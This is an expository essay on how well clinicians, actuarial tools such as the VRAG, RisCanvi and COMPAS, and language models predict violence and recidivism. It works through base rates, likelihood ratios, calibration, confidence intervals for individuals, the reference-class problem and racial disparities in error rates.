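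The objection doesn't apply to Holbrook and Grigson's predictions, though, because they had said that prison would make no difference. It also has little bearing on the jurors' decision, because the alternative to execution was a life sentence, and most of the 107 people who received one were still in prison when the study ended.

Jurors' predictions look a little better in a comparison among prisoners serving life. Jurors had judged 19 of them dangerous but spared them a death sentence by answering no to another question. Four of the 19 (21%) were violent in prison, compared with 10 of the 85 (12%) whom jurors had judged not to be a threat. At the lower rate, about two of the 19 would have been violent, so the difference could easily be chance.

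Forecasts based on a conviction also depend on the conviction being right. At Randall Dale Adams's murder trial, a psychiatrist told the jury that Adams would "continue his previous behavior". Adams went to death row, but the state later commuted his sentence and eventually freed him. It is now widely accepted that he did not commit the murder.

Supporters of the Texas system appeal to common sense. The ABA Journal quotes Gena Bunn, who led the state attorney general's work on capital cases and asked whether her readers would want to share a cell with a man who had raped and killed an elderly woman. Almost nobody would, but most people would refuse even if the risk of attack were one in a hundred, so their refusal reflects caution about their own safety rather than how likely the man is to attack someone.

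### The case for clinicians

The figure of two wrong forecasts in three comes from a 1981 review by the psychologist John Monahan. It counts only the people whom clinicians called dangerous, so it should be compared with the base rate rather than a coin toss.

In Kozol's study, a team judged 49 men dangerous and 386 safe. Over five years, 35% of the first group (about 17 men) committed a serious assault, compared with 8% of the second (about 31 men). The rate among all 435 was 11%, so the men judged dangerous had about three times the average risk, and the likelihood ratio was a little over 4. But nearly two-thirds of the men who committed a serious assault were men the team had judged safe.

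Mossman reanalysed four of the studies in Monahan's review and found AUCs from 0.48, which is no better than guessing, to 0.82, with an average of 0.67. Clinicians therefore generally did better than chance, though not by much. In *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, Mossman (2000) compares them with an airport metal detector, which nobody calls useless even though nearly all its alarms are false. Mossman acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because passengers tolerate a false alarm that delays them by only a few seconds.

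Miller and Morris (1987), in *Predictions of Dangerousness*, accept the one-in-three figure but argue that if one of three people will soon commit a grave act of violence, the three are "a very dangerous group indeed", and the law can reasonably take account of that. Still, they would never let a forecast raise a punishment above what the person deserves for the crime already committed.

*The accuracy of predictions of violence to others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) reports what is probably the most careful test of clinicians, carried out in the emergency department of a city psychiatric hospital. Psychiatrists and nurses said which patients they expected to be violent over the next six months. The researchers matched 357 of these patients one-to-one with patients of the same age group, race, sex and admission status who had not caused the same concern, so clinicians got no credit for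 knowing, say, that young men are more violent than old ones. The researchers then interviewed the patients and someone who knew each patient well, and checked official records.

In the study, 53% of the patients who had worried the staff were violent, against 36% of the others. Violence meant laying hands on someone or threatening them with a weapon. The clinicians therefore knew something useful that age, race and sex didn't capture, but they did no better than chance with women. According to *Prediction of Crime and Recidivism*, they expected 22% of the women to be violent, and 49% were. They expected 45% of the men to be violent, and 42% were.

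| Clinicians' forecasts | Follow-up | Violent among those judged dangerous | Violent among the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kozol's team: 435 released offenders | 5 years | 35% | 8% |
| Sepejak and colleagues: 408 defendants | 2 years | 39% | 26% |
| Lidz and colleagues: 714 patients | 6 months | 53% | 36% |

The middle row comes from a 1983 study of people awaiting trial. In *A Jurisprudence of Risk Assessment*, Monahan (2006) describes this study and the Lidz study as the only two tests of clinicians' forecasts in the community to appear in twenty years. The rows aren't directly comparable, because a serious assault is much rarer than a shove. Lidz's team also found much more violence than earlier researchers had, because it asked people instead of relying on records. Some of the Baxstrom patients' violence probably also went unrecorded.

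Miller and Morris thought that forecasts of violence are better for the next week than for the next five years. Mossman found little difference in AUC, with averages of 0.69 for forecasts over several days and 0.67 for those over several years. Both could be right, because more patients become violent during a crisis, so more warnings come true even if clinicians are no better at telling which patients are dangerous.

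### Judgement against rules

The psychologist Paul Meehl changed the debate in 1954 by asking whether experts forecast better than formulas. In clinical prediction, an expert decides which facts about a person matter and how to weigh them. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule specifies which facts to record and how to combine them. Most people would expect the expert to forecast better, because experts can notice things that no rule mentions.

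By 1996 Meehl and William Grove had found 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgement with statistical rules, and Monahan notes that only eight favoured the clinicians. Many of the others were close to ties, and most had nothing to do with violence. But even a tie favours the rule, because it is much cheaper and anybody can apply it.

One reason is that a rule treats the same facts the same way every time. Another is that its makers set the weights by checking what happened in earlier cases, whereas clinicians often never learn what happened to the people they assessed. Grigson told Barefoot's jury that he had examined between 30,000 and 40,000 people, but those examinations would have taught him little about his accuracy unless he had found out what the people went on to do. Holbrook did say that he had taken a job in the prison system so that he could check his opinions.

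Steadman and Cocozza used two simple facts, age and criminal record, to identify a group of Baxstrom patients who were more likely to be violent after release. Of the 98 discharged patients, 36 were under 50 and had a fairly serious criminal record. Eleven of those 36 (31%) were violent after release, compared with three of the other 62 (5%). They found this pattern in the same data they used to measure it, so it would probably have predicted violence less well in new patients.

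Even so, using the rule to decide whom to detain would have meant holding 25 people who did no harm in order to stop 11 who did. It also missed three people who were violent, bringing its mistakes to 28. Assuming that nobody would be violent would have led to only 14 mistakes, but Steadman and Cocozza saw that society was unlikely to accept that assumption, since every mistake would involve someone who went on to attack another person.

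Larger studies also had trouble predicting who would be violent. In the 1970s Michigan's prison service used records of over 2,000 paroled men to develop a rule based on six facts, such as whether a man had first been arrested before he was 15. It built the rule on half of the men and tested it on the other half, where the large difference between risk groups held up. In the lowest-risk group, 2% of the men were arrested for a violent crime during a follow-up that averaged 14 months, compared with 40% in the highest-risk group. But this means that 60% of the highest-risk group were not arrested for a violent crime in that time.

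Rules are also easier to inspect than a clinician's judgement. Anyone can check whether a published list of six questions includes ethnicity, but if a clinician is influenced by ethnicity without mentioning it, lawyers may have nothing to object to. At Victor Saldano's murder trial, also in Texas, an expert told jurors that being Hispanic made him more likely to be dangerous. The lawyers could object because the expert had said this aloud, and Texas eventually admitted that it was wrong and banned such evidence.

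Miller and Morris would still rely on clinicians in an emergency, such as when a mentally ill man is threatening to hurt his wife. A rule based on his age and criminal record would give him the same score before and after the threat.

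## The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide: from group rates to one person

An actuarial instrument is a fixed scoring rule that turns recorded facts about a person into a risk estimate. One of the most widely used is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which predicts whether violent offenders will be violent again. The Canadian researchers Harris, Rice and Quinsey based it on 618 men charged with serious offences in *Violent recidivism of mentally disordered offenders* (1993). A maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario had treated about half of the men and briefly assessed the others before they went to prison. Over an average of nearly seven years after release, 192 of the men (31%) were charged with or convicted of new violence.

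The researchers searched for facts that separated those 192 from the rest, and kept twelve. Each answer adds or subtracts points according to how much more or less often than average the men with that answer reoffended. The weights below come from the State of Tennessee's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*, a scoring form for people entering the state's care. Answers that fall between those listed receive intermediate weights.

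| Item | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lived with both parents to age 16 | Yes: −2 | No: +3 |
| Trouble at elementary school | None: −1 | Severe: +5 |
| Signs of alcohol problems, including a parent's | None: −1 | Four or five: +2 |
| Ever married or lived with a partner | Yes: −2 | No: +1 |
| Earlier non-violent offences | None: −2 | Several, or serious ones: +3 |
| Broke parole, probation or bail | No: 0 | Yes: +3 |
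| Age at the offence | 39 or over: −5 | 26 or under: +2 |
| Injury to the victim | Death: −2 | Slight or none: +2 |
| Any female victim | Yes: −1 | No: +1 |
| Personality disorder | No: −2 | Yes: +3 |
| Schizophrenia | Yes: −3 | No: +1 |
| Psychopathy Checklist, a rating of traits such as callousness | 5–9: −3 | 35 or more: +12 |

Some of these weights look perverse. A man who killed his victim scores lower than one who caused little or no injury, and schizophrenia also lowers the score, because both groups reoffended less often in the Canadian sample. The points don't measure blame. They reflect which factors were associated with reoffending among these 618 men, and those factors may have little to do with what causes violence.

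Martin, an invented prisoner, beat up another man at 25. A hospital treated the man and sent him home. Martin's parents separated when he was six (+3). He got into moderate trouble at school (+2), shows three signs of an alcohol problem (+1), has never lived with a partner (+1), has committed a string of thefts (+3) and once broke his parole (+3). His age at the time of the assault adds 2 points, the minor injury adds 1 and the lack of a female victim adds 1. He has no personality disorder (−2) and no schizophrenia (+1), and his middling psychopathy score adds nothing. His total is 16. If the other man had died, Martin would score 13, which would put him in a lower-risk group.

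Hardly any of these facts can change after the offence, so Martin can't do much to lower his score by behaving well in prison.

The VRAG sorts the totals into nine groups. The table shows how many men in each group reoffended in the Canadian sample and in a later test in Zurich.

| Group | Score | Reoffended, Canada | Reoffended, Zurich |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −22 or less | 0 of 11 (0%) | no men |
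| 2 | −21 to −15 | 6 of 71 (8%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 3 | −14 to −8 | 12 of 101 (12%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 4 | −7 to −1 | 19 of 111 (17%) | 4 of 41 (10%) |
| 5 | 0 to 6 | 41 of 116 (35%) | 6 of 41 (15%) |
| 6 | 7 to 13 | 42 of 96 (44%) | 8 of 43 (19%) |
| 7 | 14 to 20 | 41 of 74 (55%) | 11 of 34 (32%) |
| 8 | 21 to 27 | 22 of 29 (76%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| 9 | 28 or more | 9 of 9 (100%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

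The Canadian rates rise with each risk group, and the counts give an AUC of 0.76. A parole board that flagged everyone in groups 7 to 9 of the Canadian sample would have flagged 72 of the 192 men who reoffended and 40 of the 426 who didn't, a likelihood ratio of 4. Of the men it flagged, 64% would have been flagged correctly.

That is far better than the 7% in the invented town, but only because the base rate here was 31% rather than 1%. The VRAG forecasts further violence by men who have already committed a serious offence. It was never meant for the general public and can't predict who will commit a first serious offence. Tennessee tells its assessors not to give women a risk category, because research on women hasn't supported the VRAG's predictions.

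### The same scores in Zurich

*Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014) followed 206 violent and sexual offenders for seven years after their release in the canton of Zurich. It copied the Canadian study closely, and the two psychologists who scored the men didn't know who had reoffended.

The guide still ranked the Zurich men by risk fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.81), but its published rates were off by about 21 percentage points on average. Only 18% of the men reoffended, and in five of the nine groups the published rate was too high to be plausible given the Swiss data. A man with Martin's score had a 55% risk by the Canadian table and 32% by the Swiss one.

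In Zurich, the parole board that flagged groups 7 to 9 would have been right about 18 of the 49 men in those groups, or 37%, compared with 64% in Canada. The lower base rate accounts for a good part of the fall. If the likelihood ratio had stayed at 4, the odds rule would have given 47%. The rest comes from weaker separation, since the likelihood ratio in Zurich was only about 2.6. Some weakening was likely, because the Canadian researchers had fitted the weights to their own sample.

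The Swiss figures may also understate violence. Swiss criminal records show a charge only while an investigation is open, so the Zurich data could miss a charge that did not lead to a conviction, even though the Canadian data would count it. Courts had ordered therapy for 64% of the Zurich men, which may have prevented some offences.

The Zurich result was not unusual. Rossegger and colleagues list eight earlier tests in which the rate for group 7 ranged from 29% to 80%. Those tests differed in how long they lasted and what they counted as violence, but a parole board faces the same differences when it uses a rate measured elsewhere.

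The VRAG's developers published a revised version in 2013. It drops the odd-looking points for homicide and schizophrenia, and uses only the antisocial part of the psychopathy rating. It still takes one to four hours to complete, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide Revised (VRAG-R)*. In the sample used to set its norms, 80% of the highest-scoring group were violent again within five years.

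Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022), in *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, scored 478 people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder. The revised guide distinguished well between people who reoffended and those who did not, but it substantially overestimated how many would reoffend. Too few women reoffended for the researchers to test the guide on women.

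A prison service can fix poor calibration by replacing the published rates with its own, but only if it has enough local men in each group. Zurich's group 9 had seven, which is too few. Most researchers don't check calibration. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals, covering 36 instruments and 10,460 patients in 12 countries. Only one study reported calibration, and it was for an instrument other than the VRAG. They rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias.

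They also pooled four independent tests of the VRAG with more than 100 patients each, and got an AUC of 0.69. That is barely above the average of 0.67 that Mossman found for clinicians. Because the patients were different, comparing the two figures can't show which is better, but it gives reason to doubt that a formula predicts violence much better than a psychiatrist does. Ogonah and colleagues advise hospitals not to use such instruments in deciding how long to keep a patient unless tests have shown high sensitivity.

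### A margin of error for one man

In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke went further and argued that even if the VRAG describes groups adequately, a court can learn next to nothing from it about an individual.

Their argument starts from ordinary sampling error. In the Canadian sample 55% of group 7 reoffended, but another 74 men with the same scores would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. Hart and his co-authors used a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927, in which *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96:

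[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.55 and *n* = 74, the interval for group 7 runs from 0.44 to 0.66. To get an interval for one member of the group, they kept *p* at 0.55 and set *n* to 1:

- the middle term is 0.55 + 1.921 = 2.471
- the margin is 1.96 × √(0.2475 + 0.9604) = 2.154
- the divisor is 1 + 3.842 = 4.842
- the interval runs from (2.471 − 2.154)/4.842 = 0.07 to (2.471 + 2.154)/4.842 = 0.96

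By this calculation, Martin's risk could be anywhere from 7% to 96%. Hart and his co-authors concluded that the margins of error for individuals were "so high as to render the test results virtually meaningless".

Karl Hanson and Philip Howard replied in 2010 that individual intervals like this don't show how accurate a risk assessment is. The formula supports this, because once *n* is 1, the only value left to enter is *p*. An excellent instrument and a worthless one that both put Martin at 55% would therefore get the same interval.

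In an example from the 2007 paper, a player draws a card from a full, shuffled pack and wins unless it is a diamond. The chance of winning is known to be 75%, yet the formula gives a range from 12% to 99% for a single draw. As the statistician Philip Dawid points out in *On Individual Risk* (2014), one draw can only be won or lost, and such an interval is no use for describing that outcome.

The most thorough reply is Imrey and Dawid's *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015). Wilson's formula requires a sample of *n* people whose outcomes are known, where *p* is the proportion who reoffended. If *n* is 1, *p* can't be 0.55. It must be 0 if the man didn't reoffend, which gives a range of 0 to 0.79, or 1 if he did, which gives a range of 0.21 to 1. If his true risk were 20%, the second range would miss it. He would reoffend 20% of the time, so the supposed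 95% interval would contain his true risk only 80% of the time.

More fundamentally, they argue that shrinking *n* doesn't change what the data are about. They imagine two populations. In one, everybody has a 60% risk of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. In a sample from either population, with each person observed once, about 60% will reoffend, with the same random variation. So a table of single outcomes contains no information about how much individuals in a group differ in risk, and the VRAG data can't provide an interval, wide or narrow, for Martin's own risk.

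Repeated observation would tell the two populations apart. A doctor can estimate one patient's own risk of migraine by counting headaches week after week, but nobody can release Martin repeatedly under the same conditions and count the assaults. Imrey and Dawid therefore call the 55% an "individualized" risk, meaning the rate for people who resemble him in certain ways, rather than an individual risk specific to him.

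The calculation in the 2007 paper is wrong, so the description "virtually meaningless" is unjustified too. A parole board would be foolish to ignore the difference between group 2, where 8% reoffended, and group 7, where 55% did. Hart and his colleagues also objected that the intervals for the nine groups overlap so much that only three levels of risk are distinct. Imrey and Dawid distinguished five levels in the same data by taking account of the steady rise in reoffending across the groups, and a larger sample would distinguish more.

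The worry is still partly justified, because the 55% is an average for group 7 and nobody knows whether Martin is typical of it. Even if 55% were exactly right for him, the outcome would be about as uncertain as a coin toss. Imrey and Dawid say that confident forecasts of what people will do are possible only if their risks are close to 0 or 1 and somebody can tell whose risk is high and whose is low. Group 9 comes closest to this, since all nine of its Canadian members reoffended. But the interval for those nine men extends down to 70%, and in Zurich four of the seven men in the group did not reoffend.

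None of this favours psychiatrists over formulas, because a psychiatrist can't release Martin ten times to see how often he becomes violent either. A prison service, like a motor insurer, can benefit from group rates alone. If it holds high-scoring groups for longer and releases low-scoring ones sooner, violence should fall. That gives the service a good reason to use the scores, but it is a less good answer to Martin, who wants to know why he in particular must stay.

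### Which group is Martin's?

Suppose Martin is Spanish and leaves a prison in Catalonia at the age of 28. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports what share of people released there went back to prison for an offence committed within five years. The share was 50% for people under 30, 38% for men and 37% for Spanish nationals. Martin belongs to all three groups, and all three figures are correct.

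A reference class is a group whose offence rate is used as the probability that one of its members will offend. The reference-class problem is that everyone belongs to many groups with different offence rates, and the rates alone don't determine which group to use.

Combining the groups gives a rate for young Spanish men, but there is no obvious place to stop. Somebody could add Martin's schooling, then his drinking, then the street he will live on, and each addition leaves fewer people to count. Eventually the group contains only Martin, and its rate depends on the very future being predicted. Dawid considers whether the rate might settle at some stable "deep" risk as details are added, and finds no clear reason why it should and little evidence that it does. If determinism is true and the details are deep enough, the rate becomes 0 or 1.

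Doctors have the same difficulty. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, notes that valid methods can give very different risk estimates for the same patient because they use different risk factors.

This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose half the men in group 7 have a job waiting for them, and 30% of these men reoffend, compared with 80% of the others. One parole board knows only the VRAG group and gives every man a 55% chance of reoffending. Another also knows about the jobs and gives 30% to the men who have one and 80% to the rest. Both boards are perfectly calibrated, yet they disagree about every man. The second board's forecasts are more useful, but a third board that knew one more fact might disagree with them too.

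The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem arises for all the main accounts of probability, not only the one that treats probabilities as frequencies. Someone who thinks of a probability as a personal degree of belief, for instance, still has to decide which facts about Martin to base the belief on.

Dawid starts instead with a forecaster who gives each person a probability, and requires the forecasts to match the observed rates in every subgroup that anyone could pick out using the same information. Dawid proved that two forecasters who both pass this test must agree more and more closely as the number of cases grows. So a given body of information does, in a sense, determine a right probability for each person. If the VRAG group is all that anyone knows about Martin, the right probability is his group's rate.

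The theorem is about the long run, so it doesn't determine the probability for any one person, and no method can guarantee finding the right forecasts. The right forecast also depends on the information used. Dawid advises judging forecasters by how their past probabilities turned out. It may also be sensible to restrict them to a few simple facts, which a statute could specify, because forecasts based on a lot of personal detail are much harder to check. Dawid rejects the idea of a further, objective risk that belongs to the individual, writing that "there are no such things!"

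### Seventy-eight models and one prisoner

People who agree on the facts can still weigh them in many ways. Singh and Castillo studied how much the weighting matters in practice. Catalan prisons have used a risk assessment system called RisCanvi since 2009. It uses 43 facts about a prisoner, some fixed and some that can change, such as education, to rate the risk of returning to prison as low, medium or high. Staff consider the rating when they advise on parole.

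Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They built simple points systems, similar in form to the VRAG but based on RisCanvi's 43 facts, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned. They ran a computer search for good models from ten starting points and kept 78 whose error on the training data was within one percentage point of the best model's, and whose mistakes were spread about as evenly across age, sex and nationality. The models weighted the same facts quite differently, but a prison service would have had little reason to prefer one to another based on past performance.

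Two of the 78 models picked at random give a randomly chosen person the same classification 91% of the time. All 78 gave the same classification for nearly 70% of the people tested. For the other 30% or so, more than 500 people, at least one model differed from the rest, so a person's classification could depend on which model the prison installed. Most of these people had scores close to the cut-off.

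Singh and Castillo derive a formula showing that 78 models that each make wrong predictions for 35% of people, roughly the error rate here, might agree in as few as 54% of comparisons. The real models agreed more often because they tended to make the same mistakes.

All 78 models can agree about a man and still be wrong. A typical model wrongly flagged 43% of the people who stayed out of prison and missed 17% of those who returned. The models also used the same 43 facts, training data and basic design. Their agreement shows that weighting those facts differently usually doesn't change the prediction, but a forecaster who knew something else about Martin could still reach a different one.

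For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest of the 78 scores, on the principle that doubt should favour the person who could lose his freedom. This reduced the share of non-returning prisoners who were wrongly flagged to 28%, but raised the share of returning prisoners who were missed to 31%. About half of the flags were right. RisCanvi itself wrongly flagged only 5% of the prisoners who did not return, but it missed 84% of those who did.

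Catalan staff can override the computer's score, and have sometimes lowered a high one, giving their reasons. Singh and Castillo cite press reports that prosecutors then quoted the original score to argue against parole.

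## COMPAS in Broward County: scores for a rare outcome

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the best-known American counterpart of RisCanvi. It belongs to Equivant, a company formerly called Northpointe. The developers of COMPAS started in the 1990s from an older checklist, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. Defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest, including whether their parents ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, one for any new offence and another for violence. It labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

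COMPAS scores rank defendants within a local population, so a score of 10 puts someone in the riskiest tenth. It doesn't mean that the defendant will probably offend, because the rank doesn't show how often people in that tenth offend.

The company has published the outline of its formula but not the weights. The violence score is lower for defendants who are older or were older at their first arrest, and higher for those with past violence, broken release conditions, or trouble with school or work. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct the formula from scores in Broward County, Florida. The documentation implies that each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount, but in their reconstruction the violence score falls about three times as fast before age 22 as between 22 and 35. They also found low scores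 for some people with long criminal records, but without the formula they couldn't tell whether these were typing errors or what the company intended.

### The Broward data

Rudin and her colleagues could attempt this because the news organisation ProPublica had published the county's scores in 2016. Its reporters had used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were awaiting trial, since the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they matched these people to public criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

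ProPublica counted someone as a recidivist if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. Traffic tickets and missed court dates didn't count. For violent recidivism, the new offence had to be murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery or aggravated assault.

Treating any medium or high score as a flag, ProPublica found that 61% of the flags for general recidivism were right. The errors fell differently on Black and white defendants:

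| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were about twice as likely to have been flagged as white defendants who did. Northpointe replied that flags were right about equally often for both groups, as the last row shows. Both described the same results correctly. By the odds rule, if two groups have different base rates and flags are right equally often in both, the likelihood ratios must differ, so the groups can't have both the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate. Alexandra Chouldechova and other researchers proved versions of this soon after ProPublica's story appeared.

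The data also contained a mistake that most researchers missed for three years. ProPublica's records ended in spring 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had kept these late cases only if the person had been rearrested. This left 998 extra recidivists in a file of 7,214 people. Removing them lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45% to 36%, and the share of flags that were right from 61% to 52%. The racial gap in false positives remains, because the false positive rate doesn't change, and sensitivity hardly changes. But the original file overstates how often COMPAS's flags were right.

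### Arrests as a measure of crime

Even after correction, the file defines recidivism by arrest. It therefore misses a man who robs somebody and gets away with it, but counts one who is arrested for a robbery he didn't commit. Barenstein adds that the records may miss people who left Florida and offended elsewhere.

If police missed the same share of offences everywhere, the recorded rates would be too low but comparisons between people would still be fair. Suppose instead that 10% of released defendants in each of two districts commit a violent offence, and police arrest 60% of the offenders in one district and 30% in the other. The recorded rates would be 6% and 3%. A tool that predicts arrests accurately would rate people in the first district as twice as dangerous, and a test against arrest records would confirm its ratings.

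This is probably a smaller problem for violence than for drug possession, because victims often report violence, whereas police discover drug possession mostly by searching people. The problem remains, though, because many victims never call the police and many reported assaults never lead to an arrest.

### Untrained people and a two-fact formula

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS against people with little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, giving their sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time on the same defendants. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about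 as well as COMPAS.

The formula's success is the more damaging result. Crowds can be surprisingly good at guessing, but if a formula using two facts predicts about as well as a 137-question interview, the other answers seem to add very little. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models of age and criminal history, some simple enough for a judge to memorise, predicted as well as complicated ones.

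Lin, Jung and colleagues suspected in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) that Dressel and Farid had made the task unusually easy for people. The participants in Dressel and Farid's study learned after every answer whether they had been right, while a judge may never find out what happened to a defendant. Nearly half the defendants had been rearrested, so a tendency to overpredict rearrest did little harm to people's accuracy. The descriptions also contained only a few facts, nearly all of them useful.

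Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants, asking for probabilities and giving feedback to only some of them. They also added a rarer outcome, violent rearrest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, counting any probability above 50% as a yes. The last column shows the score for always answering no.

| Outcome | Base rate | People, no feedback | People, feedback | COMPAS | Always "no" |
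| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any rearrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 52% |
| Violent rearrest | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The first row repeats Dressel and Farid's result. In the second, COMPAS is much more accurate than people, but only because people predicted far too much violence, even though the instructions repeatedly gave the base rate. Predicting that no defendant would be violent would be at least as accurate as COMPAS's 89%, so that figure is poor evidence that the software can identify the violent defendants.

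Better evidence comes from how people and formulas rank defendants. Lin and colleagues used two further groups of offenders whom officials had assessed with the LSI-R, and gave some participants ten extra facts about things like work, education and drinking. These participants made little use of the facts, but a statistical model ranked offenders noticeably better with them than without them. Real case files also contain much irrelevant or misleading information. Lin and colleagues left this out, and including it would probably have made people do even worse.

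Dressel and Farid were right about their own experiment, but their result doesn't apply to most courtrooms, where case files are long, serious offences are rare and judges get hardly any feedback on their predictions. This doesn't make COMPAS good at forecasting violence, because a formula can predict more accurately than a person and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### Language models

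Large language models can read a whole file, as a clinician does, without anyone reducing it to a checklist. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) gave descriptions of Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants to GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo. All three models predicted too many rearrests, and none was more accurate than the untrained people. The best came close to COMPAS, but only when the description included the defendant's race.

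Adding a photograph made the models more accurate, even though the photographs came from an unrelated collection of faces and were not of the defendants. Mallari and colleagues think the presence of an image changed how the models answered. Instructing the models not to discriminate sometimes sharply reduced the number of rearrests they predicted. The Broward file had also been public for years, so the cases may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their measured accuracy.

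Those models are far weaker than current ones, and a newer test had better results. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) asked seven language models to judge the risk of rearrest from transcripts of 113 parole hearings. For comparison, they trained a conventional machine-learning model on 4,000 cases, each described by 91 facts from administrative records. GPT-5 outperformed that model without special training on rearrest outcomes.

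That result is striking after seventy years in which formulas usually beat judgement, though with only 113 hearings, a handful of cases could affect it. GPT-5 worked from transcripts, which include what prisoners said about their crimes and plans, while the conventional model had only the records. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from better reasoning rather than better information.

Laqueur and Copus also found that the reasons GPT-5 gave didn't reliably explain its predictions. At a real hearing, a prisoner could show that the stated reason was false, and the prediction might still stay the same.

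### How often the violence flag is right

These comparisons don't settle how much a judge should trust a flag for violence. Pollanen examines that question using a version of the Broward data that covers 4,743 people. COMPAS gave a "high risk" flag to 39.6% of the people who were rearrested for violence and 9.2% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Since 17.3% of the whole group were rearrested for violence, 47% of the flags were correct.

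In most American jurisdictions a violent felony arrest before trial is much rarer than that. Out of 10,000 defendants with a base rate of 3%, police will arrest 300 for violence. The flag would pick out 119 of the 300, along with 892 of the other 9,700, so about 12% of flags would be right. Repeating the sum at other base rates, as Pollanen does, shows how quickly the flag loses its value:

| Base rate | Correct flags per 10,000 defendants | Wrong flags per 10,000 defendants | Share of flags that are right |
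| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17.3% | 685 | 761 | 47% |
| 5% | 198 | 874 | 18% |
| 3% | 119 | 892 | 12% |
| 2% | 79 | 902 | 8% |

The top row is too favourable to COMPAS. Its high rate probably comes mostly from the way ProPublica built the file, though Pollanen attributes it to a broad definition of violence. Barenstein points out that the file leaves out everyone whose only new arrest was for a non-violent offence, who should have been counted as not violent. ProPublica's fuller file of 6,454 people has a rate of about 11%, close to the rate Lin and colleagues used. At 11%, a likelihood ratio of 4.3 would make about 35% of flags correct.

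The likelihood ratio is probably also too high. People who go on to commit burglaries or drug offences tend to have higher scores than people who are never arrested again, so leaving them out removes many likely false alarms. Correcting this helps Pollanen's argument, because the flag is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

A bigger assumption is that a likelihood ratio measured in Broward would hold elsewhere, for a narrower class of crimes. The VRAG's likelihood ratio was 4 in Canada but only 2.6 in Zurich. The Broward ratio could also rise if the most serious violence were easier to predict, but nothing in the research on other tools suggests this. Pollanen cites a review of 19 American instruments with a median AUC of 0.68 for violence. The Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted of the newer tools, had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66 in a statewide test that its developer funded.

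### Rescaling the scores

A county might respond by reporting its scores as probabilities. If it finds that 12% of defendants who score 8 or higher are later arrested for violence, it could replace the word "high" with "12%". Judges would then understand much better what the flag means. But if they still detain everyone who scores 8 or higher, they will detain the same people, with the same 119 correct flags and 892 wrong ones.

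Pollanen proves that no rescaling can avoid this if it keeps people in the same order. Some methods also merge neighbouring scores, which removes distinctions between people and can't add new ones.

Better separation requires better use of the existing facts or new facts, and some new facts may help. In *Recidivism and Peer Influence with LLM Text Embeddings*, Nath, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied low-security facilities where residents write each other notes of praise and correction. They used a language model to turn roughly 80,000 to 120,000 of these notes into numbers, and predicted recidivism from them with 30% greater accuracy than from facts known before the residents arrived.

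At a 3% base rate, though, the likelihood ratio would have to rise from about 4 to 32 for half the flags to be correct, and a 30% gain in accuracy on a more common outcome falls far short of that. Collecting such material also means reading what prisoners write to one another. Pollanen opposes gathering more invasive data to improve forecasts.

### Heavier policing and weaker flags

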